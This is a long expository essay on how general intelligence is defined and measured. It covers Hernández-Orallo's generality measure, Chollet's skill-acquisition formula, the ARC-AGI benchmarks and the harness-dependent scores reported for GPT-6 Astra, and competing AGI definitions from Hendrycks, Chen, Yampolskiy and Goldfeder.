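$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

An agent that solves everything up to a difficulty of 50 and nothing harder has a capability of 50. Its generality depends on how far its successes crowd towards the easy end:

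$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

$M$ is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. The *spread*, $S$, is zero when the curve drops straight from total success to total failure at a single difficulty. Generality, $\Gamma$, is $1/S$, so it is infinite in that case.

Suppose there are a hundred tasks, with difficulties spaced evenly from 0 to 100, and three agents solve fifty each:

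| Which fifty the agent solves | Capability $\Psi$ | $M$ | Spread $S$ | Normalised generality $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The easiest fifty | 50 | 1,250 | 0 | +1 |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 50 | 2,500 | 50 | 0 |
| The hardest fifty | 50 | 3,750 | 70.7 | −1 |

The last column is a rescaled version of generality, which makes it possible to compare tests with different scales of difficulty. It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for an agent whose success doesn't depend on difficulty. (The published formula for $\gamma$ takes the square root of a quantity that is negative for the more general agents. To get the stated range, we have to take the root of its size and put the sign back afterwards.)

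A spread of 50 doesn't show why an agent fails half the tasks at every difficulty. It might have learned half the subjects perfectly and the rest not at all, like the student with half a syllabus, or it might have an even chance of succeeding at each task. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that if an agent's chance of success falls off along a bell curve, the spread is the standard deviation of that curve. Someone who makes careless mistakes on easy tasks will therefore look less general, even if she can do every subject.

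The measure also suggests how an agent with limited resources can be general at all. Suppose a task of difficulty $h$ takes $h$ units of effort. The easiest fifty tasks then take 1,275 units, while fifty tasks spread evenly across difficulties from 1 to 100 take about 2,525, enough to solve the easiest seventy. If all tasks are equally common and equally rewarding, the agent gains most by solving the easy tasks in every subject before the hard ones in any. But this ignores the effort of starting a new subject, and the experiments on transfer suggest that people need nearly all of that effort again each time.

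### People, rats and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to data on people, other animals and AI systems. In one test, people and programs had to continue a series of letters or fill in a missing one. The difficulty of each series depended on the length and running time of the shortest program that generates it, much like the scale for Levin's search. Two of the programs looked for regular steps through the alphabet. They solved some hard series of that kind but failed simple ones that followed another pattern. One of them had higher capability but lower generality than a typical person in the comparison.

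The table gives the average normalised generality in some of the tests:

| Test | Who took it | What sets the difficulty | Average $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting dots in a maze | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 |
| Letter series | 48 people | The shortest program and its running time | 0.45 |
| Telling a new smell from old ones | 10 rats | How many smells the rat has to remember | 0.28 |
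| Recognising distorted pictures | People, macaques and 6 types of neural network | The amount of distortion | 0.54 |
| Physical puzzles | 53 orangutans | The orangutans' own scores | 0.74 |
| Video games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | The players' own scores | 0.83 |
| Physical and social puzzles | People, chimpanzees and orangutans | Scores in a reference distribution | 0.91 |

The way difficulty is defined probably explains much of the jump in the last three rows. When difficulty is based on scores, a "hard" task might mean beating 80% of the other players at a game, and an "easy" one beating 40% of them at the same game. Anyone who does the hard task has automatically done the easy one, so within each game a player passes every task up to some difficulty and fails every task above it. The figure of 0.91 therefore doesn't show that primates are more general at puzzles than people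 are at mazes.

People were both the most capable and the most general group at recognising pictures. People and monkeys reliably recognised slightly distorted pictures, but none of the networks did. However, the data included 1,472 people but only five monkeys, and covered only a narrow range of difficulties. In another benchmark, simple learning programs were more general than people of about the same capability. Even at mazes, 13% of people did worse on easy ones than on hard ones, perhaps because their strategy suited only some layouts.

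The correlation between capability and generality was close to zero or positive in most of the tests, and clearly negative in only one, where 419 programs sorted irises into species. So there was little sign that an agent has to become less general to become more capable.

### A shallow adult and a narrow specialist

On this measure, an adult can be very general without being very capable. If she solves every task up to a difficulty of 20 on the scale from 0 to 100, and nothing harder, her capability is 20 and her normalised generality is +1. A specialist who solves a fifth of the tasks at every difficulty also has a capability of 20, but his generality is 0. They would get the same score on a count of solved tasks.

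The measure is also less affected than a percentage score by adding a long list of impossible tasks, such as catching moths by echolocation. If all of those tasks are harder than anything the adult can do, her capability and generality don't change, because her curve was already at zero at those difficulty levels.

But her generality depends on how we measure the difficulty of catching a moth. If difficulty means how many people fail, the task is at the top of the scale and she remains perfectly general. If it means how much computation the task requires, catching a moth may be easier than recognising a friend's face, which nearly everybody can do. She would then be failing easy tasks while succeeding at harder ones, and her generality would be lower. The choice of difficulty scale therefore matters here as much as the choice of reference machine does for Legg and Hutter's measure. A scale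 based on computation predicted fairly well which letter series people would find hard, which is encouraging, but letter series are a very small part of what people do.

All these results are about competence. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested what agents could already do and left the ability to learn for later research. The household robot could therefore get a perfect score for generality even though its routines are fixed.

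### Chollet's price on skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the software engineer who created the Keras machine-learning library, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. He argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or enough hand-written rules. A program built this way can reach almost any level of skill at one task and still be no better at the next, and most of the intelligence in it belongs to the people who built it.

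His definition has several terms:

- *Scope* is the set of tasks over which we are measuring the system.
- *Skill* is how well it ends up performing on each task.
- *Priors* are what it knew about the task before it started.
- *Experience* is the useful information it received while learning.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the situations in the test go beyond those it learned from.

Leaving out the weights and the averages over different courses of training, his formula has this shape:

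$$\text{intelligence over a scope} \;\approx\; \underset{\text{tasks in scope}}{\text{average}} \left[\text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

Suppose two systems both end up with perfect skill, scored as 1. One has priors of 0.1, gets 0.2 from experience, and faces a test with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Its score is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The other has the same priors but trains on nearly every case that could come up, so it gets 0.7 from experience and the test has a difficulty of only 0.1. Its score is 0.1 / 0.8, or 0.125, a sixteenth as much. (The numbers are invented. Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly for a real system.)

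In the capacity notation $S(p,b)$, Chollet asks how little data the budget $b$ can contain. This is a much better question than whether some sufficient budget exists. But his formula leaves out time and computation, so two systems that each need one example can score the same even if one takes a minute and the other takes a year.

Chollet also thinks that human generality is limited. He compares the $g$ factor with physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to jump far and lift heavy things, so a battery of athletic tests would reveal a general factor. That factor wouldn't mean that the human body can do every physical task, such as living on the sea floor. He sees similar limits in the mind. For example, people are good at drawing a short route through a set of dots but bad at drawing the longest one, although the two problems are closely related mathematically. Chollet therefore agrees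 with LeCun that people are specialised. He keeps the word "general" because he thinks it only makes sense to measure intelligence relative to a scope, and the scope that interests us is the human one.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all that people mean by the word. The way Chollet's formula treats priors supports this doubt. A child born understanding mechanics would score lower on mechanics problems than a child who had to learn it, because the formula divides by what she started with. That is correct for comparing learners, but less helpful for finding out which child can fix a pump.

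### How people made and checked the ARC tests

Since nobody can compute the formula, Chollet published a set of puzzles along with it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid contains several red outlines, and in the second, every outline without a gap is filled with yellow. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. Chollet tried to hold priors constant by relying only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside.

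Computers did poorly on these puzzles for several years. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, the best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of them. It searched through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best entry reached 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes on average instead of thirty seconds. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%, but the large companies' reasoning models soon made rapid progress.

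Some of that progress may have come from training on similar puzzles. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers in the grid to colours (3 to green, 6 to magenta), though the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successes. The model will then have seen something close to almost every puzzle in the test. Chollet's definition was meant to discount skill gained this way, but such training still raises the test score.

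The foundation's response was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come with no explanation of the controls or how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The designers kept most of the games private and made them different from the public ones. They judged two games too similar if they found a program that could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This standard is lenient. If each game takes 1,000 lines and a joint program takes 1,100, the games count as distinct even though they could share 900 lines.

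### What "humans can solve 100%" means

Human volunteers' results determined which puzzles and games stayed in the tests. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that more than 400 people without special training took part in testing for ARC-AGI-2, which was meant to ensure that people could solve every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, usually for no more than twenty minutes, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

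The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true by construction, and it describes the volunteers as a group. If exactly two people in ten had finished each game, the group would have solved all of them while the average person solved one in five. The real figures are better than that, since six or more people finished many of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in making the human scores look modest, but we would expect a figure well below 100%.

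The 48% isn't the share of games that people finished, because ARC-AGI-3 also scores efficiency. For each level that an AI system completes, it gets

$$\left(\frac{\text{actions a typical successful person took}}{\text{actions the system took}}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating people. The typical person here is roughly the median of those who completed the level, so anyone who gave up doesn't count. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system that takes twice as many actions keeps only a quarter of the credit. If it takes ten times as many, it keeps 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that plays the first three as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 40%.

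This explains why the first scores were so low. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two models that came out soon afterwards. A model that completes a few easy levels by wandering around gets almost nothing, so a score of 0.5% doesn't mean that it understood half a per cent of what a person would.

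### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model on the same semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that shows the model each frame and passes on its chosen action.

Models like Astra write out a long chain of private reasoning before they act. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model can keep notes, but its private reasoning does not carry over to the next turn. With the Provider Adapter harness, the reasoning does carry over, and the model works from a condensed version of the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI's engineers had described the problem of lost context in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to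 work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which left room for only about forty frames, since each frame has 4,096 cells and each cell takes at least one character. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The best Standard score and the best Provider Adapter score also came from different settings for how hard Astra should think. The table compares like with like:

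| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra effort made hardly any difference with the Provider Adapter but mattered a great deal with the Standard harness, presumably because the model had to reconstruct so much at each turn with the Standard harness. Oddly, though, Astra did better there with no effort than with low effort.

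Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the higher score depended on proprietary software that other developers can't use. That is a good reason to prefer 62.7% when comparing Astra with its rivals, but a weaker one when measuring what Astra can do. The Provider Adapter keeps a record of earlier thoughts, which is closer to the conditions in which the San Francisco volunteers played, since they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The record also reveals nothing about the games. ARC Prize now reports results with both harnesses and labels each one.

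But a harness can contain knowledge of the games. Researchers at Duke University built one for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, after studying a few of the public games. With it, the model's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. A system that plays one unfamiliar game almost as efficiently as a person but scores 0% on another of similar difficulty is narrow in Hernández-Orallo's sense, and much of its skill came from the people who wrote the harness.

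### What Astra learned, and what it cost

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize, Chollet's foundation, had expected AI systems to remain less efficient than people, needing far more exploration even when they eventually won. It acknowledges that this was wrong for the best models, which play a game about as efficiently as people do once they understand how it works.

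Astra's notes also bear on Roitblat's argument that AI models can't be generally intelligent because people model their problems for them. Here nobody told Astra the rules or the goal. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, what each control did and which moves it still had to make. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a small program to find its way through a maze with guards, then added programs to handle combat, predict patrols and check its predictions against what happened. Astra was modelling the problems itself, which Newell and Simon's program didn't do. But people had still chosen a setting with a fixed grid, a handful of actions and a definite way to win, so Astra had less to work out than Simon's architect or the woman with an elderly father.

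The score counts only actions taken in the game, so a system can consider a million possible moves before making one without lowering its score. Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 a game if it played each of the 55 semi-private games once. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. The price of computation may well fall, but at present Astra uses a large amount of reasoning to keep its number of actions small.

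The score also doesn't account for what OpenAI's Astra learned before the test. Chollet's formula divides by priors and experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score divides only by actions taken in the game. Astra was trained on far more text than any volunteer has read, and it may have practised on many puzzle games. The volunteers had vision shaped by evolution, and many had played video games for years. Nobody knows how to measure these advantages on one scale. The private games differ from the public ones, so simple memorisation is unlikely to explain scores near 100%. It is harder to rule out training on large numbers of invented games of the same general kind, in which case a high score would show less about how Astra handles an unfamiliar kind of problem.

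In these tests, a person sees a coloured picture, while a model gets text that represents the colour of each cell. As with the mutilated chessboard, this difference in presentation probably matters. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* claims that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception rather than planning. *ARC-AGI-3* had argued the opposite, because Opus 4.6 could nearly match people at one game through the same text interface once it had the right strategy. That result shows that the text contains enough information, but not that it is as easy to use as a picture. If perception was the main obstacle, the low scores in March were weaker evidence about the models' ability to learn than they appeared to be.

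### Beyond the games

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize calls the results a major milestone but doesn't make that claim. It notes that, unlike the real world, the games are small, deterministic and closed, with goals set in advance.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more general worry, that a test built from one kind of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle. This worry applies equally to the earlier low scores and the current ones. The designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so each new version starts with a wide gap between human and AI scores. The gap of March 2026 was real, but the designers had selected the tasks to produce one, and it closed within six months.

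Because the ARC tests include only tasks that people can do, they also can't detect the limits of human generality. If people couldn't learn some kind of rule, at most one volunteer in ten would finish a game based on it, probably by luck, and the foundation would send the game back to its designer as badly made. A perfect score shows that a system can learn the sort of thing that at least two people in ten can learn in about twenty minutes. Learning to be a chemist or a plumber takes years, so comparing Astra with an adult at that kind of learning would require a very different test.

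## Which minds each definition of general intelligence admits

An average adult, a chess engine, Levin's universal search, an AI model such as GPT-6 Astra and humanity as a whole all solve problems in very different ways. Most people would say that the adult is generally intelligent and the chess engine isn't, but few of the definitions now in use imply both judgments.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

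*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. Its list of abilities comes from psychologists, whereas AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without reference to tests of human intelligence, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes.

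The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has the $g$ factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that one version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. Carrying soup without spilling it therefore earns nothing. Each of their ten abilities is worth 10 points out of 100:

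| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the role of Iran's Guardian Council | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find $k$ if $\int_0^\infty kxe^{-2x}\,dx = 1$ | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets a list of conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put some nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
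| Storing long-term memories | Recall the main conflict in last weekend's film | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The ten points for each ability are split among narrower ones. Reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding other people's beliefs, and one each for planning and adaptation. In the adaptation test, the test-taker sorts cards and must work out the unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 failed this test and got half the points for induction. Induction and adaptation are the skills closest to those in the ARC games, but full marks for reasoning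 would have added only three points to GPT-5's total.

In August 2026 the project's website still listed only these two models, so Astra has no official score. Anyone can grade a model, because the definition is a list of described tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Without fixed questions, it is harder for developers to train on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

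The definition also differs from the score. To match an adult, a system has to do well at every ability, but the score adds the abilities up, so a system with full marks for nine abilities and nothing for storing memories would get 90. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system with that score could have a form of amnesia, and they advise publishing the whole profile of ability scores.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects that an ordinary average hides imbalances. One alternative is to multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root. A system that gets 9 out of 10 for everything still scores 9, but a single zero makes the result zero, as it does for GPT-4 and GPT-5. However, this method might also wrongly give a zero to an adult who was born deaf.

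An average adult would not score 100. She would need to know the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and to solve a math problem whose answer is $k = 4$. Few graduates could do all three. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree.

They also warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model can reread a very long record of a conversation instead of forming memories, or use a search engine because its own recall is unreliable. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last weeks. That's a good practical point, but people also keep diaries and look things up, and Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his memory. A fair comparison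 needs to apply the same rule about external aids to people and machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds a similar gap in the definition, which doesn't specify whether performing when prompted is enough.

### Six definitions and five cases

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. It doesn't have to be good at all of them at once. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. The table applies this definition and five others to the five cases:

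| Definition | Average adult | Chess engine | Universal search | Frontier AI | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-educated adult's abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not quite | No | No | GPT-5 no; Astra has no official score | Yes |
| Expert level in most fields | No | No | No | Close, on written questions | Yes |
| Learning anything computable, with no limit on time | Can compute it all, can't learn it all | No | Yes, if a program can check the answers | Same as the adult | Same as the adult |
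| Legg and Hutter's measure | Unknown | Probably low | Doesn't apply | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chollet's measure | High | Very low | High, oddly | Unclear | Unclear |
| SAI (Goldfeder and colleagues) | No | No | No, far too slow | Nobody has shown it | Perhaps, with its machines |

Humanity meets the first two standards because every test has someone who can pass it. Hendrycks and colleagues say they don't want to compare an AI with everyone's combined knowledge. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) treats human intelligence, "in its individual and its civilisational forms", as the only known example of general intelligence. But the answers in the table often differ between a person and a civilisation, so a definition that fits one may not fit the other.

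The *Levels of AGI* framework, by Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines an "Expert" system as one that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. Hardly anyone could meet that standard. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Experts score about 90% in their own field, but if there were a hundred subjects of equal size, an expert who knew only her own would get 0.9% overall. As of February 2026, the best AI system had scored 48.4%, and later ones have done better. However, the exam only has questions with short, checkable answers, and much of an expert's work isn't like that.

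The third definition is Hassabis's. With unlimited time and paper, the adult can carry out any computation. But if her mind is computable, Putnam's argument shows that she can't learn everything computable. The same applies to humanity and to an AI model with unlimited outside storage. The chess engine's program can only play chess, though the computer that runs it could run any program.

The entries for Legg and Hutter's measure are vague because the scores depend on the reference machine. Levin's search has no score, since it isn't an agent that acts in an environment.

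Chollet's measure comes closest to how people ordinarily judge the adult and the chess engine. But his formula ignores how much computation a system uses, so universal search scores very well. It starts with almost no knowledge and, with unlimited time, needs only a few examples to find a rule that fits them. Astra's score is unclear because nobody can measure its prior knowledge.

An average adult is not an SAI, since there are many things she could never learn to do better than every other human. Whether humanity is one depends on what "exceed humans" means. Humanity qualifies if the phrase means doing better than any person can alone, as humanity does with chess programs and aircraft, but not if it means doing better than humanity as a whole.

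### Definitions that most people fail

One argument against several of these definitions is that they exclude most people. People are our main examples of general intelligence, and excluding the main examples of what a definition is meant to cover is a reason to reconsider it.

Definitions that require an AI to do anything a human can do often lead to this result by accident. "Anything a human can do" can mean the tasks that nearly every human can do, or all the tasks that at least one human can do. The second list includes brain surgery, writing great novels and proving hard theorems, and nobody can do everything on it. Under that reading, an AI could be better than any individual at most things and still not count as "human-level".

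There are two decent arguments for requiring AGI to exceed an average person's abilities. First, people have warned for years that AGI could transform or destroy the world, and it isn't obvious that they meant a machine with only average abilities. But "superintelligence" already describes the more powerful kind. Second, a few exceptional people do most of the important things humanity does, such as making scientific discoveries. That is a reason to care about expert-level AI, but it has little to do with what "general" means.

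A definition of general intelligence can also include most people without being based on competence. For instance, we could require a system to be able to do any job at a computer as well as a typical person with a month's training. This definition measures capacity given a fixed amount of training, and the average adult would meet it.

### Yampolskiy's case that people are not general

Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, is quite willing to exclude people. He imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people would fail too. His argument runs roughly like this:

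1. An agent is general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn.
2. Some agents can learn things that no human can.
3. So humans are not general, and neither is an AI that only matches them.
4. A general agent would be able to do whatever a superintelligence could, so AGI and superintelligence are the same thing.

His examples of things people can't learn include estimating what a speaker's face looks like from a recording, extracting passwords from the sound of typing, and telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. Machines have done all of these, at least to some degree. But that doesn't show that people couldn't learn them, and he doesn't cite experiments in which people trained for years and failed. He suggests a better test, estimating how fast people learn a task and showing that even 120 years would not be enough. This would refute the claim that people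 can learn any task within a lifetime, but not the claim that they could do so with unlimited time.

He also quotes a thought experiment of LeCun's. Suppose someone cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected its million fibres in a random order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. LeCun is probably right, since the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points. That would make the visual cortex a specialised learner. But a person can solve this problem by reasoning even if her visual system can't. An adult with a computer and a recording of the scrambled signals could work out the original order, because neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness.

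The first premise has a more serious problem. By Putnam's argument, for every computable learner there is a sequence it never learns to predict but another learner predicts perfectly. Yampolskiy limits his claim to what agents can learn efficiently, but the argument still applies, because if a learner is fast, so is a program that runs it and prints the opposite of each prediction. So no computer program could be general in his sense. People aren't general either, but their lack of generality doesn't distinguish them from any machine that anyone could build.

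A program that chooses among many algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it too, contrary to Yampolskiy's argument that an AI can avoid them this way. This also undermines his suggestion that the AI systems of 2020, combined into one, would outperform any person on average over all possible problems. Using Legg and Hutter's weights for the average wouldn't establish it either, because a different reference machine could produce a different winner.

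### The *Nature* article and its critics

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, reach the opposite conclusion from Hendrycks and colleagues. (This Chen is the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, not the Joseph Chen who applied Carnap's tests to definitions of intelligence.) They take humans as the clearest examples of general intelligence and a pocket calculator as a clear example of something without it, and they see no sharp line between the two.

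According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines the same way. In a summary for the University of California, Erika Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence: basic literacy and adequate conversation; expert performance, such as a gold medal in an olympiad and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people achieve. In their view, leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and this is already more than we require of other people.

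They mention the view that not even humans have general intelligence, but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI, so they don't really answer LeCun or Yampolskiy.

Several readers of Daily Nous objected to Chen and colleagues' argument. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues begin with a definition based on the tasks humans can do, but call it biased towards humans to require control of a body. They could fix this by limiting the definition from the start to tasks that don't need a body, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. Will Conner thought that general intelligence might require an agent to form its own goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues reply that an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent. That seems right about answering questions, but it doesn't show that such an oracle would be *generally* intelligent.

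The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised an older objection, that a huge table could in principle list a sensible reply to everything anyone might type. The table would behave just like an intelligent person, although nobody would call it intelligent. Nobody could build it, because an alphabet of 30 characters gives about $10^{1477}$ possible messages of 1,000 characters. Maudlin replies that this is irrelevant, since the table only has to show that behaviour and intelligence are different things.

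It does show that, but Chen and colleagues can still treat behaviour as evidence. Because the table is impossible, any real system that handles so many messages must be doing something cleverer than looking up the answers. Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system needn't be as big as the table, but this assumes that they are unintelligent. His claim that it matters what produced the behaviour is stronger. We trust what other people's behaviour suggests partly because we know they have brains like ours.

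Chollet's definition would give the table a score close to zero, because all its skill comes from what its makers put in. Chen and colleagues don't want to measure intelligence this way. They respond to critics who say that language models need far more data than children by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. The two are equally competent at chess, but the slower learner could master fewer other things in a lifetime.

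### Strange intelligence

The verdicts of Hendrycks and Chen depend heavily on which abilities matter most. GPT-5 scored 36 points out of 40 for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, which is 90%. It scored 21 out of 60 for everything else, or 35%. If the first four abilities together have weight $w$, its total is

$$90w + 35(1-w).$$

With the ten equal weights, $w$ is 0.4 and the total is 57%. Someone who thinks general intelligence is mostly knowledge and reasoning might set $w$ to 0.9, which would raise the total to 84.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable.

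In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in an environment. It is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are far too many of these to list, and there is no neutral way to weight them. One formula may give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible one will give a very different number. They conclude that generality is a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions, and that no single scale can capture it.

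Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI systems combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. For instance, a change to a picture too slight for people to notice can make an image classifier label it as a completely different object. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Critics take the mistakes as proof that the classifier understands nothing, but humans fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude from this that humans are unintelligent.

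On this view, an AI that makes one silly mistake may still have general intelligence, and an AI with a high IQ score may lack it. IQ tests may predict other abilities in people, but that doesn't mean they do so in machines. Hernández-Orallo's measure of generality has a similar problem, because what is easy for people may be hard for a machine.

We can still make some comparisons without a single scale. Suppose an adult scores 0.5 at chess and averages 0.9 on other everyday tasks, while a chess engine scores 1 at chess and 0 at everything else. The engine scores higher overall only if chess counts for more than about 64% of the total. Hardly anyone would weight chess that heavily, so we can safely say that the adult is more general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Their argument matters much more when we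 compare an adult with Astra, because each is far better than the other at many things and reasonable people will choose weights that give different winners.

### Goldfeder's three tests

Goldfeder and colleagues think that a definition of the goal of AI research should pass three tests. The goal must be feasible, the definition must be consistent, so that anything it calls general really is general, and there must be a way to assess progress. They apply these tests to seven published definitions and find that all seven fail. (OpenAI's definition, about systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, appears twice in their list. It fails once for inconsistency, under another source's name, and once because nobody can assess it.)

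They most often charge others, including Hendrycks and colleagues, Hassabis and Chollet, with inconsistency. They argue that human abilities cover only a small part of what is possible, so a definition based on those abilities can't be general. This argument works only if "general" means "able to do everything", which it rarely does in ordinary English. A general store, for example, sells many kinds of things but not every kind.

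Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the word in this looser way in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In an online supplement to the book, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, they agree that human intelligence isn't universal, since unaided people can't play chess as well as the best programs, but they say that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue could play only chess. The methods behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, could also produce record-breaking chess programs and play Atari games. Those methods were more general than Deep Blue but less general than people, who can also fetch milk from the shop.

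If "general" is comparative, the charge of inconsistency fails, because an AI with "human-level generality" would be one that can learn or do about as wide a range of things as a person can. Two weaker complaints remain. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that matching humans may be too modest a goal. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that we have to decide how to compare two minds' ranges before we can say that one is more general than the other. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal way to do this, and comparing Astra with an adult requires one, though the comparison with Deep Blue does not.

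The feasibility test is a useful objection to the goal of building a machine that is good at everything, because finite energy spread evenly over infinitely many tasks leaves none for each task. But Goldfeder and colleagues use it against Legg and Hutter, who proposed a way to measure intelligence, not a goal to reach. A measure can be useful even if nothing can achieve the maximum score. Legg and Hutter also give tiny weights to complex environments, so an agent trying to score well wouldn't spread its effort evenly. Their measure clearly fails the third test, though, because nobody can compute it.

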